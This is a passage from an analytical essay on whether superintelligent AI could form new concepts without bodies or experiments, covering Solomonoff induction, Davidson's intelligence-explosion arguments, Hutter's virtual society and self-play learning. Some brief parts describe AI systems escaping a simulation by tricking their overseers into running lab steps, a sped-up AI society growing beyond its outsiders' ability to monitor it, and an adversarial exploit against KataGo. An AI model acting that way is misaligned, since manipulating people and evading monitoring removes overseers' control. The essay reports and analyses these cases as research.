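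Another way to keep the answers out of the training data is to invent the physics. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) has current models work in an unfamiliar physical framework and examines induction, formulation, prediction and review as separate stages of reasoning. The British research agency ARIA gave an AI system called Albert instruments to explore virtual worlds governed by different laws, as it describes in *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*. Researchers can use these designs to test the strongest current models without reconstructing the body of text available in 1900.

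### Einstein's falling man

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) suggests why a language model would fail Hassabis's test. Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies known rules, induction finds rules in many examples, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact. He thinks that language models are good at the first two but structurally incapable of abduction.

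In his view, general relativity could not have come from induction, because Newton's theory made almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall alike. Mercury's orbit differed slightly from the theory's predictions, but astronomers attributed this to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A program that learned by reducing its errors would have had hardly any reason to change the theory.

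Einstein had an imagined experience instead. Someone falling from a roof feels no weight, and someone in a lift accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall to the floor. Acceleration and gravity would feel the same, so Einstein concluded that they were the same. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have worked out the rest of the theory from this premise. It might even have caught the mistake that led Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to discard nearly correct equations in 1913, which delayed them by two years.

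But everyone has felt weight and acceleration, so having a body does not explain why Einstein made the leap and others did not. Published physics also offered clues, such as the conflict between special relativity and Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance. Zahavy accepts that an AI system might notice a contradiction of this kind. He also suggests that interactive world models such as Google DeepMind's Genie could take the place of a physical body, since an agent could cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens. A program that only generates videos, by contrast, shows apples falling because they usually fall in the videos it learned from.

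An experiment by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) supports part of his case. They gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that the model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. A model can therefore predict well without finding the underlying concept. It is less clear that a body would have helped, since Newton could not touch the planets either. A strong preference for one simple law that covers every case might have been enough. Mullainathan recommends judging AI systems on the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as on accuracy.

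Some evidence from mathematics counts against the barrier. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan calls the result real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas from the existing literature. A system without a body can apparently form modest new concepts where it can check them by calculation. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

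### Bennett's objection to pure software

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett objects to theories that treat a program as intelligent independently of the machine that runs it. He calls this "computational dualism" because he thinks it separates software from hardware as Descartes separated mind from body. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it. Even Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs, depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of language can make an ideal agent based on Solomonoff induction behave arbitrarily badly.

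Bennett therefore treats the system as part of its environment. Its sensors and hardware form an "abstraction layer", which fixes the distinctions it can make. Within a given layer, he argues, the best possible learner always picks the "weakest" policy that fits its examples, meaning the one that permits the most. This is his upper bound on intelligent behaviour. How useful a layer is for a task γ (gamma) depends on how weak a correct policy can be in it:

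ε(γ) = max (|E_π| − |O_γ|), taken over all correct policies π

E_π is the set of everything the policy π permits, and O_γ is the set of correct responses in the task. Suppose a robot must pick five safe berries, all red. If its camera sees colour, it can adopt the policy "pick red berries", which might also cover 35 berries outside the task, so ε = 40 − 5 = 35. A colour-blind robot may only be able to memorise the positions of the five berries, in which case ε = 5 − 5 = 0. A better camera will let the second robot use the colour policy, which better reasoning cannot do.

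Bennett adds that more intelligence is not always useful. It would probably not improve a person's driving, and it does not help in interpreting random noise. His bound constrains a sealed data centre, but it is much looser for a society that can build cameras, because each new instrument changes the layer and the formula does not require the camera's owner to be alive.

### Lawrence's embodiment factor

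Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, describes the difference between people and computers with a ratio:

embodiment factor = rate of internal computation / rate of communication

Lawrence estimates that a person communicates about 2,000 bits a minute, or 33 a second. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but a common middle figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3 × 10¹³ for every bit communicated. A modern AI chip performs a similar number of operations a second but can exchange around 5 × 10¹² bits a second with neighbouring chips, which is about 200 operations per bit. Lawrence infers that human intelligence is "locked in", meaning that people cannot transmit most of what they think. They therefore spend much of their effort modelling one another, which lets a few words convey a great deal.

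This partly supports the case for bodies, because if speech and writing are such a narrow channel, the text used to train language models omits most of what its writers saw and felt. A cook's recipe leaves out how the dough should feel, because other cooks already know. But the low factor of machines is an advantage for a society of them, since a robot that has learned how dough feels can pass all of that experience to a million others. Lawrence's ratio shows that human and machine intelligence work under different conditions, but it does not set a limit on the concepts that machines could form.

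### What Friston's theory implies about machines

Having something at stake is the vaguest part of the view, and Karl Friston's theory gives it a more exact meaning. His free energy principle states that anything that keeps itself in existence acts as though it were reducing its variational free energy, the misfit between its internal model and what it senses. The formula given earlier can be rearranged as:

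F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

The first term is the distance between what the system believed before an observation, p(s), and what it believes afterwards, q(s). The second measures how well the new belief explains the observation o. F is therefore low when the system can explain what it senses without changing its beliefs much. The system can also lower F by acting so that it senses what it expected. Evolution has, in effect, built a fish to expect water. On land, everything the fish senses is improbable under its model, and it dies unless it gets back to the water.

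A sealed system therefore has only one of the two means available to an animal, because it can change its beliefs but cannot go and look. The theory does not require a body of flesh. Engineers minimise the same quantity when they train variational autoencoders, programs that learn to compress and generate images and have nothing at stake. An engineer could also program a robot to expect a charged battery, which would serve the same purpose as a fish's expectation of water. Critics object that the principle fits almost anything that persists, so it cannot distinguish living things from other things. The principle also explains little about new concepts, since the astronomers who invented the planet Vulcan made Mercury's orbit less surprising using only old ones.

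### A robot, a sensor network or a living body

Whether existing technology could meet the demand for a body depends on who is making it.

| Writer | What forming or grounding concepts requires | Would a robotic laboratory have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Sensors and motors in a real environment | Yes |
| Harnad | Perception that ties basic words to things | Yes |
| Genewein and colleagues | Raw sensor data and active testing against the physical world | Yes |
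| Zahavy | A physically consistent world in which to intervene | Yes, and a good simulation might do |
| Dreyfus | A body with human needs and a place in a human culture | Probably not |
| Lerchner | A being with experiences, not necessarily a biological one | Unknown |

There is a good argument for requiring that a system be able to act. A falling barometer and an approaching storm go together, but passive records may not show whether one causes the other or something else causes both. Someone who pushes the needle down and sees that no storm comes has ruled out the possibility that the falling needle causes the storm. A robot arm can run this test, but a network of weather stations can't, however many readings it collects.

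The case that new concepts need a living body is weaker. Being alive with survival at stake is not enough to produce scientific concepts, since bacteria meet both conditions and have none. Physicists have also formed concepts, such as quantum spin, that match nothing a human body can feel. Zahavy mentions that Kepler was guided by a Neoplatonic belief that the Sun belonged at the centre, which is a conviction rather than a sensation. If a robotic laboratory produced a concept that predicted new results, a defender of the stricter view could still say that the machine did not understand it. That may be true, but the view would then imply no limit on what a society of such machines could discover.

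### Whether a collective could get past the barrier

Genewein and colleagues suggest that the barrier might keep each individual system near the human level but not a large group of them. Computing power could keep growing, so that within a few years millions of copies might divide up problems and share results far faster than people can. The group could then be superhuman even if none of its members was a genius.

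This reply works if the barrier makes new concepts rare. If each attempt to form a useful concept has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one of a million independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million copies may amount to far fewer independent attempts. If the chance is zero, as the strict form of the hypothesis implies, extra copies don't help unless the group can do something that no single copy can.

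The society would also have to find the one good proposal among a million. Checking the proposals against existing data and for simple consistency might eliminate nearly all of them, but the rest would still need experiments, which the society could run in parallel if it had enough laboratories.

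## The view that a little observation goes a long way

Slow experiments matter much less if a superintelligence needs only a few of them. Some writers expect this because they think people have learned only a small part of what they could from the data they already have.

The history of astronomy gives this view some support. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier inferred from small irregularities in the motion of Uranus that another planet was pulling on it, and told observers in Berlin where to look. They found Neptune the same night, within one degree of his predicted position. The evidence had been in the records for years. But Le Verrier later applied the same reasoning to Mercury and predicted another planet, Vulcan. Both predictions fitted the data, and only telescope observations could show that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not.

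### Yudkowsky's flickering stars

The best-known argument for this view is a short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, stars start to change, one every second. Each brightens or dims by a factor of exactly 256, so each change carries one bit. After about seven weeks, people have received 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, and then the changes stop for ten years.

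Neighbouring parts of the message resemble each other, which suggests that it is a picture. After years of work, two theories remain. One treats the picture as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. To avoid fooling themselves, researchers show talented students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224. A second picture fits the first theory but not the second. The third shows how the objects accelerate, and researchers have to make major revisions to the remaining theory. By the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as expected.

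Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. Three frames are the minimum for seeing acceleration. If the apple has fallen distances y₁, y₂ and y₃ in frames a time Δt apart, then:

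acceleration = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / Δt²

If an apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres in three frames taken a tenth of a second apart, its acceleration is 9.8 metres per second squared, the figure for gravity on Earth. But a webcam records only pixels, so the system would also need to know the size of an apple and the time between frames.

The claim about general relativity is weaker than it first appears. Yudkowsky has in mind an ideal reasoner that starts with every computable theory among its hypotheses, so it already includes general relativity before the first frame, and the question is how much weight it gives the theory. For an apple near the ground, general relativity's predictions differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The frames therefore leave the odds between the two theories where they started, in favour of Newton's simpler one.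 The blogger titotal, who examined the passage at length in 2023, argued that countless possible universes could produce the same three frames. A pseudonymous computer scientist agrees in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023).

The story supports this view better than the apple does. Its people work out much of an alien physics from about one and a half megabytes, because they have decades to think and already know a great deal of mathematics. This is plausible, since Bernhard Riemann developed the geometry of curved spaces long before Einstein needed it. Even so, after ten years of thought, they still have to revise their theory when the third picture comes. When they decide to escape from what turns out to be a simulation, they read the aliens' physics papers, send orders to the aliens' laboratories and trick one of the aliens into mixing some vials. This takes three days for the aliens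 and half a billion years for the people.

Yudkowsky accepts that data can teach only so much, but he objects to the assumption that the limit must be near human performance. He points out that the power of a supernova is limited too. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its data efficiently.

### Twenty good questions

Suppose a million hypotheses are equally likely and exactly one is true. An observation that half of them predict and half rule out leaves 500,000, and a second leaves 250,000. The number of observations needed to find the true one is:

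log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9

On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but repeated halving narrows the possibilities quickly. Twenty halvings are enough to single out one hypothesis among a million, and thirty are enough for a billion.

It works this quickly only if the observations divide the hypotheses evenly. If 99% of the hypotheses predict the same result, an observation provides 0.08 bits on average, and a reasoner would need about 250 such observations. If they all predict the same result, the reasoner learns nothing. A more intelligent system could be much better at finding an observation that divides the hypotheses evenly, but it might then have to build an instrument to make that observation.

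### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In that example, somebody had already drawn up the list of hypotheses. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, uses every possible computer program as its list. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain how it weights them. Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit and running the result on a universal computer, one that can run any program. The chance of producing a particular program is 2 to the power of minus its length. The probability of some data x is the chance of hitting on any program whose output begins with x:

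M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p that produce x

The sum leaves out programs that only add useless bits to the end of a shorter one. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. To predict the next observation, the method calculates the share of the surviving weight that belongs to the programs predicting each possibility.

If the data so far are a thousand 1s, one program that fits them prints 1 forever, and another prints a thousand 1s and then switches to 0. The second needs extra bits to specify when to switch, so it gets less weight. A program that contains a copy of the data also fits, but it is so long that it gets very little weight. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, the method would eventually recognise even a sequence made from every 74th digit of π, which a person would find very difficult to do.

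AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, also chooses actions. Genewein and colleagues explain that it considers every computable environment it could be in, together with every computable rule for handing out rewards, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward, observes what happens, adjusts the weights and repeats. It needs no separate drive to explore, because it runs an experiment when the knowledge is likely to earn more reward later than the experiment sacrifices, and stops once it is certain enough.

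No agent does better than AIXI on average over all these environments, although a specialised agent may beat it in a particular one. AIXI is an upper limit on how much any system could learn from its experience, but nobody can build it, because no computer can carry out the calculation. Genewein and colleagues note that programs can approximate it, and that the simplest need rapidly growing computation for steady gains. Because AIXI is not computable, its list of computable worlds cannot include one that contains AIXI itself. The original theory therefore cannot describe a society of such agents, though a recent extension can.

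### The error bound

Fourteen years after publishing his theory, Solomonoff proved a limit on its total error, which Hutter calls the key result justifying the method for long, simple sequences in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. Suppose the data arrive one bit at a time. At each step, compare the probability that the method gives to a 0 with the true probability, and square the difference. Let Sₙ be the expected value of this square at step n. Paul Vitányi and Ming Li give the result in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*:

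S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 × K

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment or, if chance is involved, computes its probabilities. The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total.

Suppose K is 1,000, so the total squared error is at most 347. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to that total, so on average the method will be off by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times, however long the data continue. A small uncompressed webcam image contains more than seven million bits, so that is fewer than 1% of the bits in a single frame. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains that in a world without chance, the number of wrong predictions is roughly proportional to K.

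This is the mathematical core of Yudkowsky's argument, and it is impressive. But K is much larger for a real scene, because even if the laws of physics are short, the program also has to specify everything in front of the camera. K also depends on the programming language, which is the problem Bennett raised. Changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, but that number can be large.

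### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only the number of observations, not the amount of computation. There are about 10³⁰ programs of exactly 100 bits. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would take about 40,000 years to get through them all. Because of the halting problem, it also could not always tell whether a slow program was about to produce something or would run forever. Good shortcuts might avoid nearly all of this work, but the bound does not show whether they exist.

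It also covers only predictions, not explanations. If two theories predict the same observations, the method can forecast perfectly without identifying which theory is true. This does no harm until somebody tries something new, such as giving patients the untested molecule from the sealed drug centre.

The bound also doesn't determine when the errors will occur. A signal might flash green a million times and then turn red. The program for it is only slightly longer than one for a signal that is always green, so the bound on total error is still small. But by the millionth flash, Solomonoff induction would assign a very high probability to another green and be wrong, and in medicine a single error like that could kill a patient.

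In chaotic systems such as the weather, more precise measurements extend forecasts only slowly. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend it by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20. Even if the laws are simple, a program for this particular weather must contain its starting state to a great many digits, so K is enormous and the bound allows errors for a very long time.

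Some facts are accidents of history. The laws of physics do not imply that dogs exist, or that living things on Earth build their proteins from left-handed rather than right-handed amino acids. When an outcome is pure chance, the bound guarantees only that the method's forecasts will approach the correct odds. If an atom has a 50% chance of decaying in the next hour, a forecast of 50% counts as having no error.

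Historical facts support the view in one respect, since a single measurement can settle which kind of amino acid life uses. People have also already recorded a vast number of such facts, including the human genome, which takes up less than a gigabyte. How far a superintelligence could get without new experiments therefore depends on which facts are missing in a given field, and that cannot be derived from the bound.

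### The time it takes to think

The pseudonymous computer scientist argues in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* that some conclusions follow from the data but would take too long to reach. A map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through a list of cities, but trying all the routes between a few hundred cities would take longer than the universe is likely to last. The writer also argues that a learner must build its ideas in sequence, since nobody learns exponents before multiplication. A system may start with useful assumptions built in, but that knowledge also had to come from somewhere. The writer concludes that training an AI system will always be slow.

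The example of the cities shows less than the writer intends. In 2006, mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists, using methods that rule out huge numbers of routes at once. The worst cases may still be impossible to solve in practice, but it is hard to know in advance which problems have a good shortcut.

Readers also objected that AlphaZero took only hours to rediscover much of what people had learned about chess over centuries, and that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, so whatever evolution built into the human brain must be quite compact. The writer answered that turning DNA into a person takes a living mother and complicated development, but later accepted that a complete description could probably still be very small. One reader suggested a weaker conclusion, that learning takes either a lot of good data or a lot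 of computation. That conclusion is more defensible, and it allows for a superintelligence that compensates for scarce data with more computation.

The argument applies best to a mind that starts with no knowledge, like the one watching the apple. A real superintelligence would probably have read nearly everything people have published, so it would already have most of the ideas it needed to interpret a new observation.

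### Davidson's argument about learning algorithms

Tom Davidson applies this optimism to current AI in a Forethought article. He says in a footnote that today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. People show that much more efficient learning is possible, although the comparison omits what they see and touch and what they inherit from evolution. Davidson expects automated researchers inside a data centre to design a learning method at least as efficient as ours. To learn a job, AI systems would then need about as many examples as a human trainee, or fewer.

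Such a method might work only on the digital tasks used to develop it. Davidson replies by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess is poor at Go, but the same algorithm can learn either game. Engineers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savannah, yet people use it to study string theory.

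Davidson needs a learning method that transfers from abstract tasks to physical ones, but the human example shows transfer in the opposite direction. The ability to learn evolved in the physical world over hundreds of millions of years, and humans later applied it to abstract subjects. The transformer is better evidence, although a robot that uses one still has to learn from data about robots.

Davidson also proposes testing whether a learning method transfers. Researchers could develop the method on coding and mathematics, then try it on very different tasks, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software, old government computer systems and a few physical jobs. If it failed, they could change it and try again, whereas evolution was never directed at transfer. The plan is sensible, and similar tests of how fast systems learn in unfamiliar environments already exist. Davidson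 is less sure that training a network from scratch will become as efficient as human learning. He puts more hope in systems that learn on the job, in artificial training data and in entirely new approaches.

### Whether handicaps would stop the acceleration

Davidson describes two ways in which data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion. He calls the first the "paradigm tax". Current models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, answers and programs about it. When AI systems invent its successor, nobody will have written about it. A few papers written by the systems won't be enough, because at first the systems will still need far more examples than a person does. They could generate the examples, but that would take time and computing power.

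The other handicap is the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best training data that people can supply. AI companies are already close to it in some fields. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. To improve beyond the ceiling, AI systems must produce better examples than any they have seen. Davidson thinks they can, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but he expects improvement to be slower above the ceiling.

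He argues that neither handicap would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose an intelligence explosion would have taken four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and another month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half, so the second is still four times as fast.

This is correct if the handicap stays the same. The table adds a third step to his example, again four times as fast, and two cases he does not consider.

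| Assumption | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 4 months | 1 month | 0.25 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 6 months | 1.5 months | 0.4 months |
| The same handicap, quadrupling with each step | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| No handicap, but a two-month wait in every step | 6 months | 3 months | 2.25 months |

In the third case, progress does not accelerate at all. Davidson's example assumes very rapid acceleration, so the handicap has to quadruple each time to cancel it, which may seem unlikely. But if each step would otherwise take 80% as long as the one before, a handicap that grew by 25% per step would cancel the gain. In the last case, progress speeds up at first, but no step can take less than two months, perhaps because of the wait for a physical experiment or a new chip.

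Davidson gives reasons to expect a constant handicap. Every new technique starts without a literature, and the handicap disappears once systems learn as efficiently as people. It is less clear that checking answers would stay equally difficult as systems moved further beyond what people can judge. He would be surprised if the two handicaps more than doubled the length of the explosion, but this is an informed guess.

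One reader of the Forethought article doubts that the explosion could begin before AI systems learn about as efficiently as people do. Good researchers develop a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and when the field changes quickly, they have to update it from a few results. Davidson suggests in footnotes that people would at first continue to do the parts of the work for which there is little data. Without people's help, AI systems could rely on constant testing and long reasoning, which would be slow but might be enough.

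Davidson is more worried about computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls limited computing power one of the strongest objections to such an explosion, because AI research needs large experiments and there would be no extra chips to run them on. Some improvements also work better in larger training runs. The models use a number r, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Davidson says that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant computing power, the estimate of r should be halved. An r of 1.5 would fall to 0.75 and the acceleration would stop, but an r of 3 would fall to 1.5 and progress would still accelerate.

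### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Even an efficient learner needs some examples of each job. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear head cameras. In four months, each group would produce about 300 years of experience. Reed thinks that months of recordings from every employee of a chipmaker would be only a start. Much of their disagreement is about sample efficiency, since 300 years of experience is very little for a current language model but several careers' worth for a person.

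Companies might refuse to share such recordings, because their competitors could end up using the resulting AI. Davidson thinks that AI developers could pay them generously or train a separate system for each company. In a footnote, he describes how a deal could still fail. Three companies that supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls the missing ingredient and takes $4 of that. However the three agree to split the $9, at least one gets $3 or less and would earn more by holding out. Davidson is not sure how realistic this is. He still guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

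A year of observation may be enough for jobs with quick results, such as bookkeeping or customer support. But while 1,000 four-month recordings add up to more than 300 years, none of them shows what happened in the fifth month. An architect may not learn for ten years that a roof design leaks, and a forester may wait forty years to see which trees did well. Old repair records and forest surveys could fill some of the gap if somebody wrote down the original decisions as well as the results.

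## The view that a society of superintelligences can build its own world

Some writers expect superintelligent systems to learn mostly in simulated worlds of their own making, because events there can happen as fast as the computer allows. A forester may wait forty years to see which trees did well, but a simulation can run through forty years of growth in an afternoon. The members of a society of such systems would set one another problems, and they would need the physical world mainly for chips and electricity.

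### Hutter's virtual society

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines programs that live together in a virtual world and can design more intelligent successors. He suggests picturing an online world such as Second Life, populated by copies of human minds. He calls the residents insiders and the biological people watching them outsiders. He assumes that a large enough computer could simulate everything in nature, including people.

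Hutter expects a society with a fixed amount of computing power to develop much as ours does, with new inventions, fashions and art, except that copying things would take almost no resources. The insiders could not build a faster computer out of virtual parts, because any machine in their world would run on the physical computer. If they had no contact with the outside and knew the code of their world, they would have no laws of physics left to discover. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion implausible under these conditions, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this, and the rapid improvement of algorithms in recent years counts somewhat against it, although computing power was growing at the same time.

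If the society kept receiving more chips and used them to run its whole world faster, its members would not notice, because their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together. But if they could observe the outside world, they would see it slow down. After a thousandfold speed-up, a chip factory that takes three years to build would take three thousand years of their time.

For a while, the outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion, falling further behind as they did. Later they might be able to monitor only coarse physical quantities. Even a perfect recording might not help them, since an efficient society would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Hutter concludes that an enormous increase in speed could occur without anyone, inside or outside, experiencing an intelligence explosion.

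His analysis implies that extra computing power has different effects depending on how the society uses it:

| What the society speeds up or adds | What changes for the insiders |
|---|---|
| Their minds and their world together | Nothing they can notice, except that the outside world seems slower |
| Only their minds | More thought about each observation, but fewer observations in each year of thinking |
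| Only their surroundings | More observations, but less time to think about each |
| More members at the same speed | More inventions per year, although no individual becomes more intelligent |

A virtual world is attractive because it can run as fast as its inhabitants think. A fast mind studying a slow physical world soon runs short of observations.

Even so, Hutter's society depends on matter. Factory machines would have to make its computers from designs the insiders sent out. The society could turn a fixed stock of matter into better and better computers until the matter became computronium, hypothetical matter arranged to compute as well as matter can. It could also take in more matter, which would bring it into conflict with the outsiders. Hutter expects the insiders to want more computing power, because members who sought it would outcompete those who did not.

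Hutter also repeats an older argument for very rapid growth. Suppose engineers double computing speed every two years and are then replaced by engineers running on the computers. Each doubling still takes two years of the engineers' own time, but the calendar time halves with each doubling, so infinitely many doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. The argument assumes that the factories speed up along with the engineers. If each new generation of chips takes at least six months to manufacture, computing speed can double no more than twice a year, however fast the engineers think.

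### How AlphaZero learns from its own games

Hutter's society is hypothetical, but AlphaZero is a small working example of a closed world that produces skill. Its training in chess repeats five steps:

1. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each legal move and a value v, its estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At the start, these outputs are practically random.
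2. Before each move, a search explores about 800 lines of play. It favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried.
3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search picked each one. These frequencies, written π, are usually a better guide than p because the search has looked ahead.
4. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
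5. The program adjusts the network to reduce its errors.

Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, the error is:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

The first part shrinks as v gets closer to the real result, and the rest shrinks as p gets closer to the preferences of the search.

The earliest games are almost random, but some end in checkmate, and the side with an extra queen wins more often. Once v reflects this, the search avoids lines that lose the queen several moves later. Training then builds this avoidance into p, so the next search can start from better suggestions and look for subtler dangers. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after four hours of training. It played 44 million games over the full nine hours.

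### Problems that learners set one another

AlphaZero's opponent improves at the same rate as AlphaZero, so it is never too weak or too strong to learn from. In 2019, Joel Leibo and his colleagues at DeepMind named this kind of sequence, in which each agent's progress creates a new challenge for the others, an "autocurriculum". For example, when burglars learn to open a lock, locksmiths have to design a better one, which gives the burglars something new to learn. Leibo and his colleagues argued that suitable problems are often harder to find than a method of solving them.

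OpenAI published an example the same year. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a room with movable boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the barricades using ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move.

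Then the seekers discovered that they could stand on a box and slide it across the floor. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The trick was a real consequence of the simulator's rules, but it would be useless to a robot. How well simulated practice transfers to physical machines is a separate empirical question.

Competition can also go in circles. In rock, paper, scissors, a player can switch from rock to paper to scissors, each time beating the previous choice, and end up back at rock without having improved. Google DeepMind met this problem when it trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. It set up a league in which some agents tried to win overall while others specialised in finding their weaknesses. The main agents also had to keep beating old opponents, so they could not forget what they had learned earlier.

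Researchers on open-ended learning want a supply of new problems that never runs out. In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that a system is open-ended to an observer if it keeps producing things the observer cannot yet predict, and if studying the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict. Television static doesn't qualify because nobody can learn to predict it, and neither does a fixed textbook, because a reader eventually finds nothing new in it. AlphaZero is open-ended to a human chess player, but only within chess.

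A broader attempt was XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment that DeepMind described in 2021. Its agents practised about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, while the training system kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. The agents could then make a reasonable attempt at many games they had never seen. But every world used the same kinds of objects and the same physics, which people had designed.

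Genewein and colleagues think that training on data from agents' own interactions, in simulations and in the physical world, may overcome the shortage of good human text relatively smoothly. They also list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Evidence from games supports the idea that interacting agents create problems for one another to solve, but in all these games a program could immediately determine the winner.

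### Other minds and many bodies

A large society has two advantages over a single system. Its members are an environment for one another, because rivals, teachers and customers pose problems that a solitary mind would never encounter. If they have many bodies or instruments, they can also pool what they observe, so a million robots in different kitchens would see more kinds of dough than any one robot could.

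Identical copies in one place provide little of either, since they tend to make the same mistakes. AlphaZero learns by playing a copy of itself, but only because the copies take opposite sides and some randomness in the training leads them into unfamiliar positions. KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also trained by self-play, played millions of games against itself and still had a weakness that a different kind of player could find. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program specifically to exploit KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though it was poor at ordinary Go. It led KataGo to form a circular group of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe, and then captured the group. A strong amateur later learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

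A formula from statistics describes the corresponding loss when observers share the same view of the world. If n observers measure something and every pair of them has errors with correlation ρ (rho), the average of their measurements is as accurate as that of this many independent observers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a million observers, the effective number is about 100 if the correlation is only 0.01, and 1 if the correlation is 1, as it is for perfect copies reading the same thermometer. Sending the copies to different places or giving them different instruments lowers the correlation, which raises the effective number far more than adding another million copies to the same room.

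Hutter notes that an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but says it isn't obvious that larger groups keep getting more intelligent without limit. He also sees no clear positive link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is.

### Why computation seems to add nothing

A theorem of information theory appears to rule out much of what a closed society might hope to learn. Let W be a fact about the outside world, X the data a system holds about it, and Y anything the system computes from X. According to the data processing inequality:

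I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and a laboratory test gives the right answer 90% of the time in either case. On average, the test supplies 0.53 bits, while certainty would take one bit. A society that built a million virtual worlds from the test result would still have at most 0.53 bits of information about the drug.

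AlphaZero seems to contradict the spirit of this theorem, since it began with little more than a page of rules and ended with a great deal of chess knowledge. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it is hard even to describe what AlphaZero gained using standard theory. One branch of the theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, the trained network contains hardly more information than the rules and the training program, because anyone could recreate it by running the program again with the same random numbers. Yet the network takes up megabytes and plays better than any human.

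Finzi and colleagues attribute the problem to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect chess from the rules at once and would have nothing to learn from AlphaZero. For an observer with limited computing power, a description of the training program is very different from the result of running it on thousands of processors.

### Epiplexity

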